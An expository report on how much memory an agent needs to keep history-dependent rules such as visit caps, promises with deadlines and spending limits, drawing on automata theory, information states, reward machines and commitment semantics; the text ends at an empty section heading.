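# What an agent must remember to keep promises, quotas and other rules that depend on the past

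## Rules that depend on the past, and how to measure the memory they need

A history-dependent rule can allow or forbid the same act in the same present situation, depending on what happened before. For example, a museum pass might be good for two visits a year. Its holder may enter if she has visited once this year but not if she has visited twice, even though the gate and the unmarked pass look the same in both cases. Promises, spending caps, limits on working hours and duties to take turns all work this way. Anyone who wants to follow such a rule has to keep some information about the past, or rely on someone or something that does.

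How much they have to carry is a question with exact answers, provided the rule is precise enough. The answers come mostly from automata theory, the part of computer science that studies simple machines reading strings of symbols, and from control theory, the engineering discipline of steering systems over time. Both start from the same few notions. An agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done up to now, in order. Its *memory state* is what it currently retains of that history. Once an event has slipped out of memory the agent cannot go back for it, so each memory state has to come from the previous one and the newest event alone:

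$$m_{t+1} = u(m_t, e_{t+1}),$$

where $u$ is some fixed updating procedure. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call this object an "agent state". The notion is broad: a window of the last few observations qualifies, and so does a full probability distribution over facts the agent cannot see.

Moral philosophers also study duties that depend on the past. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, listed prima facie duties, meaning considerations that make an act one's duty unless something weightier counts against it. The first on his list "rest on previous acts of my own", and they are fidelity, which comes from having promised, and reparation, which comes from having done wrong. Gratitude, the next entry, rests on other people's earlier acts, so it needs a memory too. Ross was arguing against G. E. Moore's view that the right act is whichever one produces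 the most good. Suppose a man could do equal amounts of good by keeping a promise and by helping somebody to whom he had promised nothing. Ross would not hesitate to say that his duty is to keep the promise, and since the two acts do equal good, only the past can make the difference. A follower of Moore also needs memory, if only to work out who is counting on what, but treats the past as evidence about consequences. Ross's promise-keeper thinks "much more of the past than of the future".

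### Which pasts an agent may confuse

Most of a history is irrelevant to any given rule. The pass holder can forget the weather, the exhibitions and the dates of her visits. To define exactly what she can forget, call two histories *equivalent* if the same continuations would keep the rule after either one. Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues (2022), in *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?*, express this as equality between two sets, each containing the continuations that would keep the rule after one of the histories. A year with no visits so far and a year with two both comply with the rule, but they aren't equivalent, because one more visit is allowed in the first and breaks the rule in the second.

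For the pass there are four classes of equivalent histories: no visits, one visit, two visits, and three or more. A *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and changes state by a fixed table, can check the rule with one state for each class. It starts in the state for no visits. Each visit moves it to the next state until it reaches the last, where it stays because a broken cap stays broken. Other events don't change its state. The verdict is "kept" in the first three states and "broken" in the fourth.

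By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in 1957, a finite automaton can judge a rule if and only if the rule has finitely many classes of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state per class.

No machine with three states can correctly check a rule that allows at most two visits. Consider four histories, with zero, one, two and three visits. At least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. Call their visit counts $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$. After $2-i$ further visits, the first history has exactly two visits and satisfies the rule, while the second has more than two and breaks it. The machine gives both the same verdict, because it read the same events from the same state, so one verdict is wrong. The same pigeonhole argument applies to any rule, because inequivalent histories always have some continuation that separates them.

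One state per class is also enough. If two histories are equivalent, they stay equivalent when the same event is added to both, because they already agreed on every continuation that begins with that event. The next class therefore depends only on the current class and the newest event, so a fixed table can list every transition.

The *minimal memory* of a rule is this number of classes, or its base-2 logarithm if measured in bits. The pass takes 2 bits, whereas a diary of which days included a visit would take 365 bits for a year, nearly all of them unnecessary. A pass for $N$ visits has $N+2$ classes, which for a thousand visits comes to just under 10 bits. Counting therefore takes little memory, but rules need much more when many separate facts matter at once. Someone who must never visit any of fifty museums twice has to know which ones she has already seen. Every subset of the fifty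 is its own class, so this rule takes a little over 50 bits. Some rules have no finite minimal memory. "Never withdraw more than you have deposited" has a different class for every possible balance, so no finite automaton can check it unless the balance has a ceiling.

### Memory for choosing well

An automaton of this kind settles whether someone has kept a rule. An agent usually wants something besides, and has to choose acts that serve its aims within the rule or at the price of breaking it. Control theory has its own measure for that job. An *information state* is a summary of history that predicts the next reward and predicts its own next value. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, write the two conditions as follows, with $h_t$ for the history, $z_t$ for the summary, $a_t$ for the act and $R_t$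 for the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid z_t, a_t], \qquad \mathbb{P}(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{P}(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

Once the agent has the summary, the rest of the history would not improve its forecast of the reward or of the next summary. For the summary to serve as a memory state, the agent must also be able to update it from the newest event.

Neither condition is enough on its own. A summary can predict today's reward perfectly and still have discarded the information that tomorrow's reward depends on. Self-prediction alone is useless because, as Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) observe in *Bridging State and History Representations*, a summary that never changes predicts itself perfectly. Together the conditions are enough for optimal choice, which can be proved by working backwards from the last step. At that step only the immediate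 reward matters, and the summary predicts it. For any earlier step, suppose the best achievable value from tomorrow onwards depends only on tomorrow's summary. Then today's best value is a reward plus an expectation over tomorrow's summary, and today's summary determines both.

Subramanian and colleagues credit the first informal definition of an information state to Huibert Kwakernaak's 1965 work on adaptive control, and formal versions for linear systems to Bohlin in 1970. They also trace the idea back to Nerode's 1958 definition of "state" as a summary sufficient for mapping a system's inputs to its outputs. The two ways of measuring memory therefore have a common origin. An information state has to be sufficient for working out rewards instead of outputs, a change that Hans Witsenhausen hinted at in 1976.

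The information state can have fewer values than the rule's own automaton has classes. In a version of the museum example with payoffs, each visit is worth 1 to the pass holder, and each visit beyond the second brings a fine of 3. If she sees everything, her information state has three values: no visits, one visit, and two or more. The automaton's last two classes merge because the next visit brings the same fine from either one.

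Suppose instead that the reader at the gate registers only half of all visits, at random, and displays nothing, that the fine falls on registered visits beyond the second, and that the bill arrives in December. The rule still has four classes, but she can no longer see which one she is in. After two visits the chance that both registered is 1/4, so a third visit carries an expected fine of $3 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14$, or about 0.38, and is worth making. The expected fine is 0.75 for the fourth visit, which is still worth making, and 1.03 for the fifth, which is not. Her best plan is to go in four times and stop. To do that she has to count to four, which takes five memory states, one more than the rule's automaton has. An exact information state, which must predict the expected fine correctly after every history, cannot be finite, because the probability that at least two visits have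 registered keeps rising towards one (1/4, 1/2, 11/16, 13/16, ...) and never repeats.

In a partly hidden world, the standard information state is the *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a belief, unlike a full history, need not grow with time, but that the main difficulty is planning for infinitely many possible beliefs. But exact beliefs aren't always the best summary. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, a machine's wear is hidden until someone inspects it, and its condition at the last inspection and the time since then together form an information state. An operator can track these without knowing how fast the machine wears.

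Some rules should never be broken, whatever the odds. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) develops a theory for such cases, in which the agent guards against the worst possible outcome and ignores probabilities. One summary it discusses is the set of hidden states still compatible with what the agent remembers. For the pass holder with the faulty reader, that set after two visits is "none, one or two registered", so a cautious person stops there. She again needs little memory, because she treats every visit as registered, but she gives up the third and fourth visits.

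An information state can also be smaller than the rule's automaton if the count is kept in an *external record*, meaning memory held outside the agent. Suppose the gate displays how many visits the pass has left. What the holder sees on Tuesday morning is then an information state by itself, and she can forget everything before Tuesday. Engineers do the same thing on paper with *state augmentation*. They add the memory state to the description of the present, so the rule no longer depends on the past. A window of recent events is a poor substitute. A holder who remembers only the last thirty days has forgotten her January visit by March, and Sinha and Mahajan use finite windows as their simple example of a memory that can fail the two conditions.

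An information state is sufficient for optimal choice but can be more than an agent needs. In Ni and colleagues' ranking of summaries, one that predicts all future observations is also an information state, and any information state is enough to recover the best achievable value of each act, but the reverse is not true in either case. For example, suppose a bill will arrive either today or tomorrow, whatever the agent does. An information state must distinguish these cases to predict today's reward. If a day's delay makes no difference to the agent, the best values are the same in both cases, so the agent can forget which one it is in.

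### Telling, keeping, and keeping at full value

People often combine at least three questions when they ask how much memory a rule needs: how much it takes to tell whether someone has kept the rule, to keep it at all, and to keep it without giving up value. All three answers are different for the two-visit pass with a working gate.

An auditor checking whether the holder kept the rule needs all four states. The holder can keep it without memory by never going in. To get full value she must go in twice and then stop, which takes three states. The gate looks the same every day, so only her memory can change what she does. If she were in the same memory state at her first and second visits, she would keep visiting forever. She therefore needs a different state for each visit and a third in which she stays out.

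Abstaining is the crudest version of a more general strategy. In *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022) study how many memory states an agent needs to keep a rule of the form "nothing bad ever happens" whenever keeping it is possible, in an environment that may be hostile and may force some of the agent's actions. If everything the agent may still do after history A is also allowed after history B, then a plan that is safe after A is also safe after B. Under a cap, the classes of histories can be ordered this way, from strictest to most permissive. So the agent can always act as if it had already used the largest amount that would still leave it a safe way to continue. It can do this without keeping a count, provided it knows its environment. This holds even when the environment forces some spending on it, and also for counters that reset or halve.

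Assuming the strictest history fails when two classes of history each permit something the other forbids. Suppose a patient must never take both of two drugs that interact. A nurse gives her a first dose of either drug A or drug B, and she must then choose and take a second dose herself. The second dose has to be the same drug as the first. Neither history is stricter, so she has no safe assumption and needs two memory states, or one bit, to choose correctly. Checking whether she has kept the rule takes four states (neither drug, only A, only B, both).

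Colcombet and colleagues prove that, for rules with finitely many classes, the memory needed in the worst case equals the size of the largest collection of unbroken classes in which none is at least as permissive as another. The lower bound again follows from the pigeonhole argument. A hostile environment produces a history from one of these classes, makes the agent commit to one of equally many options, and then continues so that the rule is broken if the option doesn't match the history. An agent with too few memory states must sometimes choose the wrong option. The memory saved compared with a full audit depends on the rule. For the rule "leave at least one of these ten reserves untouched", an auditor needs 1,024 states, or 10 bits, while the agent needs only 252, just under 8 bits.

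These figures apply to memory that can use the layout of its surroundings when it updates. Bouyer and colleagues study portable memory, which reads only the events that bear on the rule and so works in any surroundings. Portable memory sometimes needs more states, and deciding whether a given number is enough is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The rule's own automaton always suffices, so its number of states is an upper bound. *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (2025) uses the same bound for rules about endless runs, such as a duty to repeat an action forever.

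Abstaining also fails when a rule requires an act. Suppose the pass holder has promised a friend to visit exactly once in June, on any day she likes. She breaks the promise if she never goes or if she goes every day, and those are her only fixed policies if all the days look alike to her and she has no memory. If she instead goes each day with probability 1/30, she makes exactly one visit with probability $(29/30)^{29}$, about 37%, and no other constant daily probability does better. One bit of memory, recording whether she has already visited, is enough for her to keep the promise. A calendar is also enough, because she can plan to go on the 12th without remembering past visits. Sinha and Mahajan note more generally that when an agent's memory falls short of an information state, random policies can beat fixed ones, and policies that vary with the date can beat policies that don't.

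For the question about value, a lower bound applies to any kind of memory. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that faces one of several environments and doesn't know which. In two of these environments, near-optimal behaviour passes through the same visible state with probability at least $\rho$, and the actions that are good there in one environment are bad in the other, by a margin of value $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. They prove that an agent close enough to optimal in both must arrive at that state with a different distribution of memory states in each environment. The distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is at least $1-\eta_1-\eta_2$. Each $\eta$ is the agent's permitted shortfall from the optimum divided by $\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$, where $\gamma^t$ discounts for the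 time $t$ at which it arrives. If arrival is certain, $\gamma^t$ is 0.9, the margin is 10 and the permitted shortfall is 0.9, then each $\eta$ is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

In their setting, the hidden difference is a fixed feature of the environment. The proof relies mainly on the fact that the same memory produces the same acts, which is equally true when the hidden difference is something the agent itself did last week. The same reasoning shows that the agent doesn't need to remember which past it had if some act is good enough after either one.

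### Forgetting the rule and forgetting the count

An agent can forget both the *progress record*, which is what has happened so far that bears on the rule, and the *rule text*, which is the content of the rule itself. The rule text may be written in English, in temporal logic (a notation for statements about before and after) or as a reward machine (an automaton that outputs rewards). Counting states measures only the progress record. For the two-visit pass, the progress record takes 2 bits. The rule text takes 16 bits as a table with an entry for each combination of four states and two kinds of event, plus 4 bits to mark the states in which the rule counts as kept.

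Because a rule's text stays fixed, an agent can copy it once and keep the copy anywhere, but a copy of the record goes out of date at the next relevant event.

Losing count of past actions is different from forgetting the rule that limits them. Someone whose visits are limited, and who remembers the limit but has lost count, knows she has a problem. She can ask at the desk, or stay out to be safe. If she remembers both of her visits but forgets that there is a limit, she has no reason to ask and walks in. Language-model agents, whose memory demands researchers have begun to measure, could forget either the count or the rule. When the rule is a promise to act, even forgetting what has been done can be hard to repair. Someone who can't remember whether she has paid a debt has no safe default, because paying again costs money and not paying may break her word.

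How a rule is stated determines what belongs in its text and what belongs in the progress record. "Keep your promises" is a short text that never changes, and under it making a promise is an event like any other. If the only promise an agent can make is to meet a friend on some day of the coming year, then before the year begins her progress record must distinguish 366 cases: no promise, or a promise for one of 365 days. Once she has promised the 12th of May, she could instead move the date from the record into the text by writing a new rule, "meet him on the 12th of May". This saves no memory, because the 8 or 9 bits that name the day must still be stored somewhere, but the date is now fixed text that she can write on a card and leave by the door.

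## A promise to do something later

An agent can stay within a cap by doing nothing, but that would break a promise to act. For example, an office robot might promise the staff that it will bring a cup of coffee within three steps of being asked, where a step is one tick of its clock. Its designer gives it one point for each cup it brings on time and nothing for a cup nobody asked for.

This reward depends on the past. When the robot has just put a cup on a desk, the scene looks the same whether somebody asked for coffee two steps ago or nobody asked at all, but the robot earns the point only if somebody asked. A *Markov decision process*, the usual model of step-by-step choice, cannot represent such a reward, because its next state and reward depend only on the present state and the act. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, used a coffee request of this kind to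 introduce *non-Markovian reward decision processes*, which keep the Markov assumption for how the world changes but let the reward depend on everything that has happened. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, the standard way to find an optimal plan, does not apply directly to these processes, because it assigns one value to each present state, and here the same state can have different values after different histories.

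### The promise as a formula and as a table

Bacchus and colleagues write such rewards in a temporal logic that looks backwards. Let $c$ mean that someone asks for coffee at the present step, and $g$ that the robot delivers a cup at the present step. The robot earns its point whenever this formula is true:

$$g \;\wedge\; (\ominus c \,\vee\, \ominus\ominus c \,\vee\, \ominus\ominus\ominus c) \;\wedge\; \ominus(\neg g \;\mathsf{S}\; c).$$

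The signs $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". $\ominus$ means "one step ago", so $\ominus\ominus c$ means that someone asked two steps ago. $\mathsf{S}$ means "since": $\neg g \;\mathsf{S}\; c$ is true if someone has asked at some point and the robot has delivered nothing after that. The whole formula is true when the robot is delivering now, someone asked one, two or three steps ago, and no cup has arrived since. Without the last condition, the robot could collect three points for one request.

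To keep the example small, assume that nobody asks again until the previous request is over. A finite automaton with four states can then award the points:

| Memory state | Someone asks | Robot delivers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request open | 3 steps left | No request open | No request open |
| 3 steps left | – | No request open, 1 point | 2 steps left |
| 2 steps left | – | No request open, 1 point | 1 step left |
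| 1 step left | – | No request open, 1 point | No request open |

For any two of these states, some continuation earns different points depending on which state it starts from, so by the reasoning behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, no automaton with fewer states is enough. Remembering the promise takes 2 bits. Without a deadline, it would take one bit, to record whether the promise is open or closed. A deadline of $k$ steps takes $k+1$ states, so a countdown needs about as much memory as the museum pass's count of visits.

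A small change of wording can require the agent to remember far more. Suppose people may ask for coffee at any step and want it exactly three steps later. The robot then has to remember, for each of the last three steps, whether somebody asked, which makes eight cases. For a delay of $k$ steps there are $2^k$ cases, so a delay of a thousand steps takes a thousand bits of memory. Bacchus and colleagues give the general form of this rule as a simple, natural example in which an optimal plan needs exponentially many distinctions.

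### Putting the memory into the world

State augmentation attaches the automaton's state to the description of the present. Write $s$ for the state of the world, $q$ for the memory state, $a$ for the act, $L(s')$ for the relevant events on reaching $s'$, and $\delta$ for the table above. The augmented process moves as follows:

$$P(s', q' \mid s, q, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

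The world changes with the same probabilities as before, and the memory state changes according to the table. Whether a delivery earns a point now depends only on $q$ and the delivery itself, so ordinary planning methods work again.

Suppose the kitchen is one step from the desk, and the robot picks up a cup whenever it reaches the kitchen. Ignoring requests, there are four world states: the robot is at the desk or in the kitchen, with or without a cup. Pairing these with the four memory states gives sixteen combinations. In four of them, the robot is at the desk with empty hands. If no request is open, it can do anything. With three steps left, it can wait one step, because the round trip takes two. With two left, it must leave immediately, and with one left, it is too late. A plan based only on the robot's position and whether it holds a cup has to prescribe the same action in all four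 cases.

The robot doesn't need this memory if it sets off as soon as it hears a request and never goes to the kitchen for any other reason. In the kitchen, the cup in its hand shows that someone has asked, so it goes back to the desk. The cup is an external record, so the robot can keep its promise with no internal memory. But it gives up the spare step, which it could have used to answer a ringing phone.

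### How the translation works

Working out the memory states by hand takes some cleverness, and Bacchus and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that does it automatically. The algorithm relies on *regression*, which takes the present state and a formula about the past and computes what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now.

In the coffee formula, when the robot delivers, a request must have been open and at most two steps old one step earlier. If nothing happened at that earlier step, the request must have been at most one step old the step before it, and brand new the step before that. This gives three yes-or-no facts to track, which have eight combinations. But only four can occur, because a brand-new request is also at most one step old, and a request at most one step old is also at most two steps old. These four combinations are the rows of the table.

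The algorithm collects facts of this kind for each world state. It then works forward from every starting point and labels each state it reaches with the set of facts that are true there. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the labeled states form an ordinary Markov decision process with the same probabilities as the original and the same reward along every possible history. An optimal plan for this larger process is therefore optimal for the original one, and the robot can follow it by updating its label after each observation. If the reward formulas have total length $L$, each world state receives at most $2^L$ labels.

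Collecting every part of every formula is quick but can create needlessly separate states that a later stage has to merge. Collecting only what regression requires should give the fewest states, but it can take exponentially many rounds. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) presented the first reported software for these problems, and its experiments raised doubts about one of the earlier claims of minimality.

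What an agent can forget also depends on where it is. In one example from Thiébaux and colleagues, the agent earns a reward when $q$ is true now and $p$ was true two steps ago, but it can reach a state from which $q$ can never become true. A translation that tracks every part of the formula everywhere produces eight augmented states, while one that stops tracking in that state produces six.

The agent's own plans can also make history irrelevant. A second paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), adds the history as extra variables and lets the planner determine which ones matter. In its example, the agent is rewarded for delivering an item within five stages of an order. In bad weather, attempting the delivery may be too risky, and once the planner has determined this, it can ignore the time of the order in those states.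 Analysing the formula alone could not have revealed this, because it depends on the best plan.

### Finite traces and several promises at once

Later work replaced the backward-looking logic with logics that look forward over a finite run of events. The duty behind the coffee reward then reads

$$\Box\,\bigl(c \rightarrow \bigcirc(g \vee \bigcirc(g \vee \bigcirc g))\bigr),$$

where $\Box$ means "at every step", $\rightarrow$ means "if ... then", and $\bigcirc$ means "there is a next step, and at that step". The end of the run matters here. If someone switches the robot off one step after a request, before any coffee has arrived, the formula is false, because the steps at which the robot could have delivered never come.

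*LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) uses a richer logic that can also describe repeating patterns. How much memory a rule takes doesn't determine how hard it is to write down. For example, if the robot promises to answer every second request, it needs only one bit, to track whether the count of requests is odd or even. But neither the backward-looking logic nor the simpler forward-looking one can express that rule.

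Brafman and colleagues build one automaton per rule and run them all alongside the world. They prove that if each automaton is as small as possible and each rule keeps its own reward, the combination has no redundant states. A designer can therefore add a promise by adding one automaton, without rebuilding the rest.

The sizes multiply, however, when there are several promises. Ten independent promises without deadlines have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations of open and closed. If each has its own three-step countdown, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million. The robot can store this easily, since a million states take only 20 bits of memory. Planning is harder if the planner must consider every world state combined with each of the million memory states. The number of memory states can be much smaller if the promises aren't independent. If ten colleagues can each ask for coffee but only one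 request can be open at a time, there are three countdown states per colleague plus one state with no request, which makes 31 states, or just under 5 bits.

### Reward machines

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, use a similar device. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *reward machine* as a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards. The table for the coffee promise is a small reward machine. The paper's own example has two states. The agent moves to the second state when it picks up coffee, and from there it earns a reward by delivering the coffee.

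An agent learns faster when it is given the machine than when the reward function is hidden from it, as is usual. Suppose the robot delivers a cup with two steps left and earns a point. It can use the table to work out what the same delivery would have earned in each of the other three memory states, such as with one step left or with no request open, and learn from those imagined cases too.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a store in which the agent can read and remove only the newest item. The agent can then keep a promise to come back from a maze by the way it went in. It stores each move on the way to the treasure, then takes the moves off the stack one at a time and reverses them. The agent must store the whole route, which takes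 40 bits for twenty moves in four directions, but it has to read only the top item to choose its next move. A plan that reads one item is far smaller than a plan with an entry for every possible stack, and the paper gives a test for when reading the top few items is enough.

Agents can also try to infer the machine from the rewards they receive, but noise makes this harder. If the value of a timely cup varies randomly between 0.9 and 1.1, a learner that treats every reward as exact will try to explain the variation by past events. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, point out that existing methods then either find no machine that fits or produce one that "explodes in size". Their method uses machines that output probability distributions over rewards, and it treats two machines as equivalent if their average rewards agree after every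 sequence of events. It requires a known bound on the noise.

All this assumes that something reliably detects the events. A robot that mishears a request will be wrong about what it has to do, even if it updates its memory correctly. Designers usually write the detector, called a labelling function, by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the need for a separate labelling function, and *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and links their events to what the agent sees.

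### Kept, released or broken

A designer sets the points in the coffee example, but a promise is also a relation between two parties. Computer scientists who model such relations, following Munindar Singh, call the party who owes the act the *debtor* and the party who can claim it the *creditor*. A commitment has a condition (someone asks) and a content (coffee arrives within three steps). Once the condition is met, the commitment can end when the debtor does what it promised, the creditor releases the debtor, or the deadline passes.

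Releasing the robot from its promise has the same effect on its memory as delivering the coffee. If the person who asked says "never mind" with two steps left, the automaton goes back to "no request open" and the robot can forget who asked and when, because every continuation is now worth the same as if nobody had asked. Release adds a column to the table but no new state. While the request is open, however, the robot may need to remember who made it, so that a passer-by can't cancel someone else's coffee. With ten colleagues and one request at a time, remembering this again takes 31 states instead of four.

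What the robot can forget after a breach depends on the rule. Under the designer's scheme, a missed deadline only forfeits a point, so the robot can forget it immediately. Under the rule "never miss a deadline", one breach breaks the rule permanently, so the automaton needs a fifth state that it never leaves. A breach may also create a duty to repair, like Ross's duty of reparation. Suppose the robot must apologise after missing a deadline, and one apology covers all its misses so far. It must then remember that it owes an apology until it gives one. New requests can arrive in the meantime, so each of the four states needs two versions, with and without an apology owed, which makes eight states, or 3 bits. If the robot has to say whose coffee was late when it apologises, it must remember that too.

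A robot at its desk with empty hands and one step left is certain to fail, so remembering the request can no longer affect the points it gets from its designer. But Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, mention a common convention that an agent unable to keep a commitment must inform those who depend on it. Under that convention, the robot still has to remember who is waiting.

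Durfee and Singh are dissatisfied with the usual conditions for dropping a commitment. One is that the agent believes it can no longer succeed. Another is that it no longer thinks the goal worthwhile, which would seem to let it abandon its partners for anything slightly better. They propose that, when success depends partly on luck, an agent can promise a result with a certain probability. It keeps that promise if it follows a plan with at least that probability of success, even if the plan fails this time.

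Promises of this kind require the robot to remember more than the countdown. Suppose it stands beside a coffee machine that works on seven tries in ten, and it has promised coffee within three steps with probability at least 0.9. Two tries are enough, since $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. If the robot tries in the first step and fails, it has to try only once more. If it answers the phone in the first step instead, it must be ready to try twice. In both cases it has no coffee and two steps left, so it must also remember whether it has already tried.

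The robot also cannot make a new plan that meets the original figure of 0.9. After two failed tries its best chance of success is 0.7, even though it has done nothing wrong. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) proves that this can happen in general. In the paper's method, an agent that replans partway through calculates the chance of success it would still have under its existing plan, and its new plan must meet that figure instead of the promised one. The progress record should then include the updated figure. An auditor also needs to know more than the outcome, because the cup may be missing through bad luck or because the robot never tried.

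### Promises that conflict

A robot may also be unable to keep all its promises. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give each norm a weight and a temporal logic formula, which they turn into an automaton. At every step, their planner chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty, counting each later step at 99% of the one before.

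They tried this on a simulated vacuum cleaner. Keeping the rooms clean had weight 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200 and preventing injury to people 40,000. When a puddle that would harm the robot was due to dry up in three steps, the robot waited, accepting a penalty of $1 + 0.99 + 0.9801$, or about 2.97, to avoid one of 200. When there was broken glass on the floor and a person had a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step, waiting a single step would have carried a penalty of at least 5,001, so the robot cleaned up the glass and accepted the damage to itself. In another version, it could warn the person instead, at the risk of interrupting a phone call. It gave the warning, with an expected penalty of 103.96, nearly all of it for leaving the glass on the floor forever.

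This planner needs more memory than one automaton state per norm. After each step it reconsiders which norms to count as suspended at each past time, given what has happened since. To avoid rereading the whole history, it keeps a list of the memory states it could be in and the lowest cost of reaching each. The time and storage it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, so Kasenberg and Scheutz expect it to become impractical even for moderately sized sets.

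Suspending the coffee promise would stop its countdown. The robot would incur the promise's weight as a penalty and get one more step, without asking the person who is waiting. That may be reasonable for a cleaning duty, but the creditor is normally the one who can grant more time on a promise. The planner also records the delay only as a penalty. If lateness should create a duty to apologise, the designer has to add that duty as another norm and record the suspension as an event. The discounting is also awkward because it penalises a breach less the later it comes, which Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call debatable.

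### What it is to remember a promise

So far, this report has treated remembering a promise as being in the right memory state. Philosophers disagree about whether a person needs more than the information that she promised and has not yet acted. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) supports the view that she does. On this view, someone who decides to do something later forms an intention, a lasting state that guides her other plans and that she does not normally reconsider.

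Grünbaum (2026) argues in *Memory and Commitment to Do* that information alone is not enough. Leonard Shelby, the main character of the film *Memento*, cannot form new long-term memories and leaves himself notes. When he reads "Find him and kill him", he can't tell whether it is a plan, a plan he has already carried out, or an order for someone else. (Chatbots that start each session afresh are in a similar position.) A fuller note would solve that problem by recording whose plan it was and whether he had carried it out, but Grünbaum's main objection would remain. Even if the notes were inside Shelby's head and he remembered facts about his decisions perfectly, he would still have to decide whether to act on a fact each time it came to mind. On Grünbaum's view, remembering a commitment means that the commitment itself persists and becomes active again at the right time, not that the person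 consults a description of it.

Reconsidering a decision can change what a person does, as well as waste her time. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes someone who must do an unpleasant job before Friday. She could put it off each day, but each delay raises the risk that something will prevent her from doing it at all. Suppose she counts the effort as 10 if she would do the job that day and 6 if she would do it later, and counts the extra risk from each day's delay as 1. On Sunday she prefers Monday to Tuesday, because the effort counts as 6 either way and Monday is safer. On Monday she compares 10 today with $6 + 1$ tomorrow, and puts the job off. She does the same on Tuesday and Wednesday. She may remember Sunday's decision perfectly, but she does not use that memory in the comparison.

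The abstract considers three replies from researchers who explain such behaviour as a series of choices about the next step. Someone who does the job early may not have found it costly. The rising risk may lead her to adopt a policy for controlling her own choices, or she may rehearse the whole sequence until it runs as a single unit. The abstract rejects all three, arguing that they still treat every decision as being about what to do now and use memory only as a source of information.

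Planning theory suggests a more direct reply. An agent can work out a plan on Sunday for every augmented state, including "Monday, job not done", and on Monday it can look up what to do instead of deliberating again. Its memory state only holds information, but the stored plan connects that information to an act. Grünbaum could answer that the stored plan now serves as the intention. That seems right, but it narrows the dispute. The details of each promise can be in a notebook, as long as the agent itself has a lasting disposition to act on them without reconsidering.

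The information view also handles promises better than private plans. Her plan to do the job on Monday may give her little reason to do it then, but a promise to a friend is itself a reason. Suppose breaking her word adds a penalty of 4. On Monday, the total for delay is then $6 + 1 + 4 = 11$, which is more than 10, so she does the job even if she reconsiders every morning. This protection lasts only while the promise outweighs the temptation. If the penalty were only 2, she would put the job off. An intention in Bratman's sense is meant to hold even when that comparison favors delay, though it must still respond to new information. If her friend releases her on Sunday night, she needs to notice that the promise has ended, which requires an up-to-date progress record as well as a firm intention.

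## A cap on total spending

Unlike the robot's promise to bring coffee, which ends when the coffee arrives, a spending cap stays in force after every purchase, and each purchase reduces the amount left to spend. Suppose a buyer may spend at most 100 dollars a month on office supplies. One month she buys a 60-dollar chair and then 15 dollars' worth of paper. Another month she buys a 15-dollar lamp and then 60 dollars' worth of ink. In both months she can spend up to 25 dollars more, so the two histories are equivalent. She can forget what she bought, in what order and why, as long as she remembers that she has 25 dollars left.

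The number of totals she must tell apart depends on the prices. If prices are whole dollars, each of the 101 permitted totals from 0 to 100 is its own class, as each permitted number of visits was for the museum pass. Remembering the total then takes just under 7 bits. If everything costs exactly 20 dollars, there are only six permitted totals (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100), and remembering the total takes less than 3 bits. Raising the cap to 119 dollars would not change this, since she could never spend the extra 19.

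Sometimes she can even confuse different totals. If everything costs either 30 or 40 dollars, she can reach eight permitted totals: 0, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. But after 80, 90 or 100 she can't buy anything else, so those three form one class and she needs six states. Minimal memory depends on what can still happen, and a large cap with few possible purchases may take less memory than a small one with many. (An auditor needs one more state in each case, for a broken cap.)

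The purpose of a purchase matters only if the rule mentions it. If the buyer may spend 60 dollars on food and 40 on travel, she must track two totals, with 61 × 41 = 2,501 possible combinations, or a little over 11 bits. Refunds make the order of transactions matter slightly. Someone who spends 120 dollars and then returns a 30-dollar lamp ends at 90 dollars but exceeded the cap before the refund. The auditor's extra state is enough to record that.

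### When the cap must always hold

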